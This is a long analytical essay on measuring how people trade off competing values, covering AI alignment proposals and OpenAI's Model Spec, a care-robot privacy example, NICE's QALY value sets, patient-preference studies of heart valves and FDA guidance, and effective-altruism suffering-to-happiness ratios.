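A moral graph can resolve some conflicts that a graded series assumes. If one card is about respecting a person's privacy and another about protecting them from harm, a wiser card might be about agreeing with the user in advance on whom the robot should call. But the user may not have made such an agreement, or the chosen person may not pick up. The robot then has to decide whether an 8 per cent chance of injury justifies calling somebody else. The graph can't settle that, because an arrow between two cards shows which is wiser but not by how much. Klingefjord and colleagues also left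 the last step, training a model on the graph, to future work.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject a goal that most of these projects share. They object to a group of assumptions: that people act more or less reliably on their preferences, that a utility function can represent those preferences, and that an AI system should maximise it. The standard model makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to

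e^(β × U(c)),

where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the logistic model behind pairwise comparisons.

The model treats all errors as random, so it misses systematic bias. It also can't separate what people want from how well they choose, because reversing the signs of both β and U leaves β × U unchanged. A user who wants an alert and usually chooses well therefore gives the same answers as one who wants silence and usually chooses badly. The data alone can't rule out the second user, however implausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't reliably solve the problem.

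Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that a utility function ranks every pair of options, while people may hold values that they can't put on one scale. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences shift with context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it could agree on. For the care robot, users, families and nurses would be asked what a good care assistant may do when a patient tells it to call nobody, instead of which outcome they prefer.

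A standard of this kind still has to settle conflicts between values. Ziegfeld and colleagues point out that designers have to make trade-offs because a single system often can't satisfy every value fully. Suppose everyone agrees the robot should respect a refusal unless there are clear signs of serious injury. Its sensors report a probability of such an injury, and somebody must decide whether 8 per cent is a clear sign. Whatever they decide, the robot's behaviour will switch at some probability, and an observer could calculate an exchange rate from that switching point.

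This reply shows that some weighting is unavoidable in practice, but not that the weights should come from a survey or that one set should apply everywhere. The stakeholders could set the line at 8 per cent by negotiation and choose a different one for live video without contradicting themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people will put their values on a common scale. Clara's alert setting could be such a task, though Frank's could not if he is an absolutist about privacy. A general-purpose assistant does too many things for one utility function to cover.

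### What AI companies do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how conflicts are settled. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two clash, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Users and app developers cannot override a few hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Most other rules are defaults that people can change. For example, a user who asks for insulting jokes about themselves should normally get them, despite a default against abuse.

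No amount of usefulness to the user can outweigh a hard rule, so there is no exchange rate between the two. Within a level, the model has to use judgment, guided by lists of considerations that OpenAI says don't amount to "a single mechanical rule". For example, when an action might have side effects, the model should prefer reversible steps that are in proportion to the task, while still trying to finish quickly. The list doesn't specify how much delay to accept for a given gain in reversibility.

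OpenAI's staff write these rules. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. OpenAI reports that real agreement is often possible once people write a trade-off down precisely. It also argues that such choices will still be necessary with more intelligent models, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

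The October 2026 version relies even more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. This is meant to help models act well in situations that their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the five values often conflict and that the document is necessarily about trade-offs. He still sees it as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Neither approach specifies how much of one value should be given up for a given gain in another.

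The Spec also contains worked examples, which could serve as cases in a graded series. According to OpenAI's March account, these usually lie near an important boundary. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. For the care robot, silence at 1 per cent and an alert at 50 per cent would be examples of this kind, because they only narrow the exchange rate to somewhere between 2 and 100.

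Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI rule that lets the model consider how a user might feel after more thought and point out, for example, that they may regret an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Armstrong's plan depends on such predictions, because an AI would estimate most of a person's reactions without asking. Under OpenAI's rule, an estimate that Clara would want an alert gives the AI a reason to ask her about it but does not permit the AI to send one.

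### Public input and tests

Companies have consulted the public mostly about the wording of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the most widely supported ones. Klingefjord and colleagues list some of the resulting rules, such as "The AI should be fun." They object that such principles are vague and that there is no indication of which should take priority when two apply.

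OpenAI said in February 2025 that it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. Later that year it asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank alternative answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with what the Spec implied. The rankings largely agreed with the Spec, and the company changed some of the text where they didn't. This exercise came closer to measurement, but it produced edits to the Spec, not a set of weights. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company again asked the public where they disagree with the balance it had struck when it released the October 2026 update.

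Researchers have also measured how models behave when written principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, they were at least five times as likely to break the company's Spec. Some of the disagreement came from principles that contradicted each other or could be read in several ways. The models in that study are now old, but OpenAI acknowledged again in October 2026 that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

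Even a clear instruction may lose its effect during a conversation, as often happened in simulations by Liscio and colleagues. They tested four ways to steer a model, two that used written instructions and two that directly altered the model's internal activity. Steering added little for two of the three models when the simulated user was already pushing in the same direction. The effect of direct alteration weakened less than that of written instructions, but using it to steer in one of the directions made the conversation less coherent.

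Measured preferences do enter AI systems by another route, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common training method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The comparisons involve trade-offs, for instance between frankness and kindness, and training passes these on to the finished system. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected the result. The raters also follow instructions from the company, so their choices partly reflect its written principles. If raters consistently prefer kindness where the Spec calls for frankness, the model may learn to weigh the two in a way that nobody chose, and the company would have to test the finished model to find this out.

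## How stable must the answers be before a decision can rest on them?

Answers that are too unsteady for one decision can be good enough for another. Suppose the care-robot user starts to prefer alerting the family when the chance of an injury is somewhere between 5 and 10 per cent, which makes an injury 10 to 20 times as bad as a breach of privacy. If 30 per cent of the alarms from the robot's injury sensors are real, the robot should alert the family, and it should still do so if the user's switching point doubles on a retest. If only 8 per cent are real, which is between 5 and 10 per cent, the answers don't settle what the robot should do, even if the user repeats them exactly.

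### Working back from the decision

Let q be the share of alarms that are real. After an alarm, the average harm is q × I from silence and B from an alert, so an alert is better when I / B is above 1 / q. This critical exchange rate, 1 / q, depends on the sensors, not on the user. The table compares it with the user's range of 10 to 20.

| Share of alarms that are real | Critical exchange rate | Better option for this user | Switching point that would change the decision |
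|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | silence | below 1% |
| 3% | 33 | silence | below 3% |
| 8% | 12.5 | unsettled | depends which side of 8% it lies |
| 15% | 6.7 | alert | above 15% |
| 30% | 3.3 | alert | above 30% |

Health economists call this threshold analysis. Pharmac, the agency that decides which medicines New Zealand funds, describes it as calculating the value a variable would need to reach to change the outcome. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), a guidance document on medical devices, recommended the same approach for surveys of patients. If the decision would be the same whatever a number's value, uncertainty about that number may not matter. But as the lecture *Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses* points out, a threshold analysis doesn't show how plausible the critical value is. A researcher needs evidence of how far answers move to judge that.

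For a user with a switching point of 8 per cent and moderate noise, a single series gives an estimate between about 5 and 13 per cent two times in three. In the experiment with vinegar drinks, changing the opening question doubled the average switching point. Together, the two effects could turn 8 per cent into 26. If 30 per cent of alarms are real, the decision to send alerts stays the same even at 26 per cent. If 15 per cent are real, it stays the same at 13 per cent, but doubling the switching point to 16 per cent would reverse it.

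Researchers should therefore compare the critical rate with a range of answers that covers different wordings as well as different days, and different people if one rule will apply to them all. Repeating identical questions gives too narrow a range. Sometimes the easiest remedy is to improve the equipment. For example, sensors that raised the share of real alarms from 8 to 30 per cent would settle the decision without another question to the user.

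### One setting for everyone

Answers that are too unsteady to guide a decision for one person can still support a rule for many people, because random errors partly cancel when answers are averaged. Suppose a manufacturer wants a single setting for all its robots. Users' real switching points average 8 per cent and typically lie 3 points from that average, and each user's answer also contains a random error of typically 4 points. A randomly chosen user's answer therefore misses the group's real average by about √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the average of n answers misses it by about 5 / √n points. Now suppose that every interview also opens at 50 per cent, which raises all the answers by 4 points.

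| Users interviewed | Random error in the average | Shared bias | Real differences between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| 25 | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| 2,500 | 0.1 points | 4 points | 3 points |

With 2,500 interviews, the manufacturer gets an average very close to 12 per cent. If 10 per cent of alarms are real, the manufacturer will choose silence, although an alert suits the average user. A hundred interviews split between two opening cases would be more useful because they would expose the bias.

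More interviews can't remove real disagreement either. Suppose the manufacturer corrects the bias and sets every robot to 8 per cent. If switching points follow a bell curve, about a quarter of users switch only above 10 per cent and would rather the robot stayed silent.

In this example, personal settings would do worse than a single setting based on the group's average. Even without the bias, a user's single answer typically misses that user's real switching point by 4 points, while the group's average misses it by 3. A personal setting is more accurate only when the random error is smaller than the real differences between people. Taking each user through the series four times would halve the random error to 2 points, making personal settings the better choice.

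If each user answers only once, the most accurate setting is a weighted average of the user's own answer and the group's average. The user's answer gets 3² / (3² + 4²) = 36 per cent of the weight, so a user who answered 16 per cent would get a setting of 10.9 per cent. The typical error falls to 2.4 points. Some users will still object to a robot that is set to a compromise between their own answer and strangers' answers.

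### Choosing when the answers don't settle the matter

When 8 per cent of alarms are real, the critical rate of 12.5 falls inside the user's range of 10 to 20. The most cautious rule is to choose an option only if it is best at every rate in the range, but that rule gives no answer here, where the user needs one. If the robot does nothing until the rule gives an answer, it protects privacy by default. The rule also favours researchers who report their ranges too narrowly, since a narrow range gives an answer more often.

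Another rule is to minimise the largest regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. If the injury is as bad as 20 breaches, the average harm is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 breaches from silence and 1 from an alert, so silence has a regret of 0.6.

| | Regret if the injury is as bad as 10 breaches | Regret if it is as bad as 20 breaches | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
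| Stay silent | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Send an alert | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rule favours an alert, but its choice depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are the hardest part to measure. If the user switches at 25 per cent even once, the range extends down to an exchange rate of 4. The largest regret of an alert then rises to 0.68, and the rule favours silence.

The decision can also depend on the unit used to measure harm. Suppose that 7 per cent of alarms are real. When harm is counted in breaches, the largest regret is 0.4 for silence and 0.3 for an alert, so the robot should send an alert. When harm is counted in injuries, a breach is worth between 0.05 and 0.10, and the expected harm from silence is fixed at 0.07. The largest regret is then 0.02 for silence and 0.03 for an alert, so the robot should stay silent. Both calculations use the same answers from the user, and those answers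 don't show which harm should be the unit.

A researcher could instead ask more questions. For the user with moderate noise, ten repeated series would narrow the estimate from a range of 5 to 13 per cent to one of about 6.8 to 9.3. That would settle the decision if 12 per cent of alarms were real, but not if 8 per cent were. A mistake is hardest to avoid near the user's real switching point, but it also does the least harm there. If that point is 8.5 per cent, wrongly sending an alert when 8 per cent of alarms are real wastes only 0.06 of a breach each time. More questions also won't help if the user thinks neither option is better within some range, and they may do harm if they lead the user to settle on an arbitrary figure.

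The robot could also let the user decide by asking aloud, "Shall I ring your daughter?" An unconscious user can't reply, but silence makes a real injury more likely. Suppose that 8 of every 100 alarms are real, and that 6 of the 8 injured users don't answer, nor do 9 of the 92 unhurt users, because they are asleep. Then 6 of the 15 unanswered alarms are real, or 40 per cent, which is high enough to justify an alert at any exchange rate in the user's range. The robot therefore doesn't need to settle the user's exact exchange rate, only to estimate how often injured and unhurt users fail to answer, which is easier. Asking has drawbacks, though. Most of the interruptions are needless, and a concussed user may insist that nothing is wrong. A person's values may also be no steadier when deciding on the spot than when answering a survey.

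### One set of health values for a whole country

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines England's health service should pay for, partly by comparing their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) with a threshold. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. A value set, based on the public's answers to trade-off questions, then turns each description into a number on the scale from death to full health.

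The threshold is itself a range. NICE (2025) announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY and that a new value set would follow. NICE was approving 91 per cent of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluated each year, and it expected the changes to add three to five approvals. Most of its decisions were therefore too far from the threshold for the changes to affect them.

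On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), an article from the ABPI, the British trade association for the drug industry. The new set is for a version of the questionnaire with five levels of severity for each problem instead of three. Walker's *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* describes the set as reflecting the population's current preferences.

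Such a change can help some patients and harm others. Suppose a new set raises the value of a poor state of health from 0.4 to 0.5. One hypothetical treatment restores people in that state to full health for ten years, and another gives them two more years of life in the same state.

| Treatment | Cost | QALYs gained, old set | Cost per QALY, old set | QALYs gained, new set | Cost per QALY, new set |
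|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores full health for ten years | £180,000 | 6 | £30,000 | 5 | £36,000 |
| Adds two years in the poor state | £32,000 | 0.8 | £40,000 | 1 | £32,000 |

The treatments switch sides of the £35,000 limit, although the drugs and patients are the same. In its consultation, NICE reported that life-extending medicines for conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective under the new set. It acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out because their treatments may become less cost-effective.

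NICE's analysts reached these conclusions by recalculating past decisions from a sample of 39 appraisals, and the ABPI did the same with 71. This is a more useful test than asking the public the same questions twice, which shows how far the values move but not which patients would gain or lose a treatment as a result.

NICE proposed that all standard analyses use the new set and that companies convert data from the older questionnaire. Using one set in every analysis limits the damage from some errors. If the set overstated every gain in health by a tenth, treatments would keep the same order by cost per QALY, and a lower threshold would correct the error. But if the set were wrong only for the severe states, it would still favour some groups of patients over others, and no single threshold could correct that.

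### Choosing a heart valve

A decision can be safe for a group and still uncertain for the people in it, as a study of heart valve replacement shows. Surgeons can replace a narrowed aortic valve by opening the chest, or doctors can insert a new valve through an artery. Marsh, Hawken and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-centered benefit-risk analysis of transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, asked 219 American patients to weigh the two. Each question offered a choice between a less invasive procedure and an improvement in something else, such as a lower risk of death. The size of the improvement changed over three steps, depending on the patient's answers.

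The last column below converts each difference between the procedures into a common unit, in which avoiding open surgery is worth 1. For example, patients would on average accept 3.86 extra percentage points of risk of death to avoid open surgery, so a risk of death 2.9 points lower is worth 2.9 / 3.86 = 0.75.

| Feature | Catheter valve compared with surgery | Loss patients would accept to avoid open surgery | Value of the difference |
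|---|---|---|---|
| Invasiveness | no open surgery | – | +1.00 |
| Death within a month | 2.9 points lower | 3.86 points | +0.75 |
| Disabling stroke | 2.5 points lower | 6.69 points | +0.37 |
| Greater independence within a month | 23 points higher | 13.94 points | +1.65 |
| Dialysis | 1.5 points lower | 6.21 points | +0.24 |
| New pacemaker | 3.3 points higher | 6.98 points | −0.47 |
| Years for which doctors know it works | 10 fewer | 17.42 years | −0.57 |

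The total is 2.97 in favour of the catheter valve. Multiplying this by 3.86 gives 11.5 points, so the catheter valve's risk of death could rise from 1.1 to 12.6 per cent before the average patient became indifferent. Marsh and colleagues report the same figure. The calculation treats every extra point of risk as equally bad, and 12.6 per cent is well above the range of 0.5 to 5.3 per cent that their model covered.

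The table also allows a better test of how wrong the patients' answers could be without changing the conclusion. The advantages add up to 4.02 and the drawbacks to 1.05, so patients would have to mind the drawbacks nearly four times as much, relative to the advantages, before surgery became the better choice on average. Even if patients gave no weight to avoiding open surgery, the other advantages would outweigh the drawbacks by almost three to one. The conclusion could therefore hold despite a doubling like the one in the drink experiment. This is mainly because the clinical evidence favours the catheter valve on most features, so patients give up little by choosing it.

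Patients differed a good deal, which the average does not show. On average, they would give up 17 years of track record to avoid open surgery, but only 47 per cent would give up the ten years that the catheter valve requires. Some patients who would give up far more must have pulled the average up.

Marsh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that 79.5 per cent of patients would prefer the catheter valve overall. They couldn't count preferences directly because each participant answered questions about only three or four of the six comparisons. The simulation drew its weights from the spread of answers and also varied the clinical results. Inconsistent answers from one patient would widen that spread in the same way as differences in values between patients, so the simulation can't separate the two.

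Marsh and colleagues assume that patients' mistakes average out, and acknowledge that starting everyone at the same level may have anchored the answers. The sample was younger and healthier than the usual candidates for these procedures, and four-fifths had already had treatment. One author worked for Edwards Lifesciences, which makes catheter valves. These problems would not easily reverse a fourfold margin for the average patient, but a doctor still has to ask each patient, since about one in five may prefer surgery.

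### What regulators check

American regulators have accepted evidence of this kind for about a decade. On 30 March 2026, the FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) replaced the 2016 guidance on medical devices. The new guidance is not binding, and companies do not have to submit such evidence. It covers more decisions than the 2016 version, from permission to test a device on people to enforcement after the device goes on sale.

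A graded series of hypothetical cases helped the manufacturer NxStage get permission for patients to use its dialysis machine at home without a carer present. *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the company used the threshold technique with 142 patients, who were willing to accept the extra risk in return for easier access to treatment. According to MDIC, a medical device consortium, this was the first time that measured preferences had helped to clear a device through the route for products similar to existing ones. Hogan Lovells adds that the FDA has seldom relied on such evidence.

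Patient preferences don't override safety. *Guidance Breakdown* (The FDA Group, 2026) describes a hypothetical example from the guidance in which some patients would accept a device's high risk, but the FDA may still refuse approval because better design and manufacturing could reduce that risk. This is a sensible limit on threshold analysis, which compares only the options presented.

The new guidance calls for tests of logic and consistency, confidence intervals and sensitivity analyses. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) reports that people who complete a survey on their own should first go through a tutorial and a quiz. The guidance also warns against extrapolating beyond the levels in the survey, so a regulator following it would give little weight to the 12.6 per cent figure for heart valves unless patients had considered risks that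 high.

The international draft guideline on drugs, which the FDA has also published, suggests more specific checks. Researchers can include a choice in which one option is plainly worse, ask for both age and year of birth, and time the answers to catch people who rush. They can also look for inconsistent answers from the same person. According to the draft, most such checks can't prove that an answer should be thrown out, and researchers who do remove answers should report the results with those answers included. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, June 2026) reported that drug companies and industry groups were asking how results from one region could apply to another.

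These checks catch carelessness but don't measure stability well. A choice with one plainly worse option is the easiest kind, and participants in the kidney studies hardly ever changed their answers to easy choices, even when they reversed about one in five hard ones. The draft doesn't call for a second session on another day. A retest would probably change nothing for a result like the heart-valve one, but it would be worth the expense where the average switching point is close to a drug's actual risk, or where a doctor will use one patient's answers to choose that patient's treatment.

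### Ratios of suffering to happiness

Some people would like to use exchange rates for much larger decisions. Members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, disagree about whether to prioritise preventing human extinction or preventing futures with vast suffering. One proposal is to ask how many units of happiness a person thinks are needed to make up for one unit of suffering, and compare that with how many they expect the future to contain for each unit of suffering. Someone who requires 100 and expects 1,000 thinks the future will be good on balance, and has reason to protect it from extinction. If they expect only 10, they have more reason to work on reducing suffering.

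A graded question could measure the required ratio. Respondents would give the smallest X for which they would create a new world where 100 people suffer terribly and X people flourish. A person who answers 10,000 requires at least 100 flourishing lives for each life of extreme suffering. The proposal is to survey a few hundred members of the movement with about thirty such questions, partly to find out whether people who give high numbers on some questions also do so on the rest.

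Supporters of the method accept that answers may change within weeks and that some people will more or less make them up, but argue that making up the numbers and then reasoning from them is often better than making up the whole decision. They expect the method to be most useful to people with extreme ratios, whose priorities would change only if their answers changed dramatically. This is the same reasoning as in the robot example. If a donor expects 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, any answer between 200 and 1,000 would lead them to prioritise reducing suffering. If their answers range from 10 to 1,000, they can't tell which to prioritise, because some answers fall below 50 and others above it.

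The comparison works only if both ratios use the same units. A survey about whole lives of extreme suffering can't be compared with a forecast that counts hours of mild discomfort. Agreement between the thirty questions wouldn't solve this problem, because it would show only that some people consistently give more weight to suffering than others do. A donor's decision depends on whether their required ratio is above or below 50, and their rank in the group doesn't show that. The forecast may also be less precise than the survey's ratio. Someone who can't say within a factor of 100 how much happiness the distant future will contain for each unit of suffering would gain little from measuring their own values more precisely. Even a clear result would leave open how much a donation could achieve for either cause, and how many other donors already support it.
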